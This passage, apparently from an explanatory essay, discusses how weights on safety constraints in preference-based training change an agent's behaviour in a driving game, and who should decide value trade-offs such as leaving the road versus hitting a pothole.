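| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Almost no driving on grass, more contact with potholes and cars |
| 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Very few potholes and no cars hit, more driving on grass |
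| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Less driving on grass, more cars hit, slightly more potholes hit |

The small change from 1 to 0.98 replaces a demand for the largest possible lead with a target of 3.9 points. The last row also shows an unintended side effect. The car hit more potholes because collisions with other cars pushed it into them. Ordinary preferences also mattered for safety, since the rater disliked clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but had not yet reached it. Such a clip counts as safe, so her objection was recorded in the label as an ordinary preference, and in this game the researchers kept the weight on ordinary preferences at 1.

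An emphasis in the instruction hides these trade-offs inside each rater's judgment. Kazantzidis and colleagues put them in a short list of numbers that anyone can read and change, but the designers choose both the numbers and the harms on the list. That is appropriate if the raters are extending the designers' judgment. Coyne points out that deciding between conflicting values is itself a task that someone in one of the three roles has to do. A city that licensed such cars could ask a representative group of residents whether leaving the road is worse than hitting a pothole, and have the developer set the weights accordingly.
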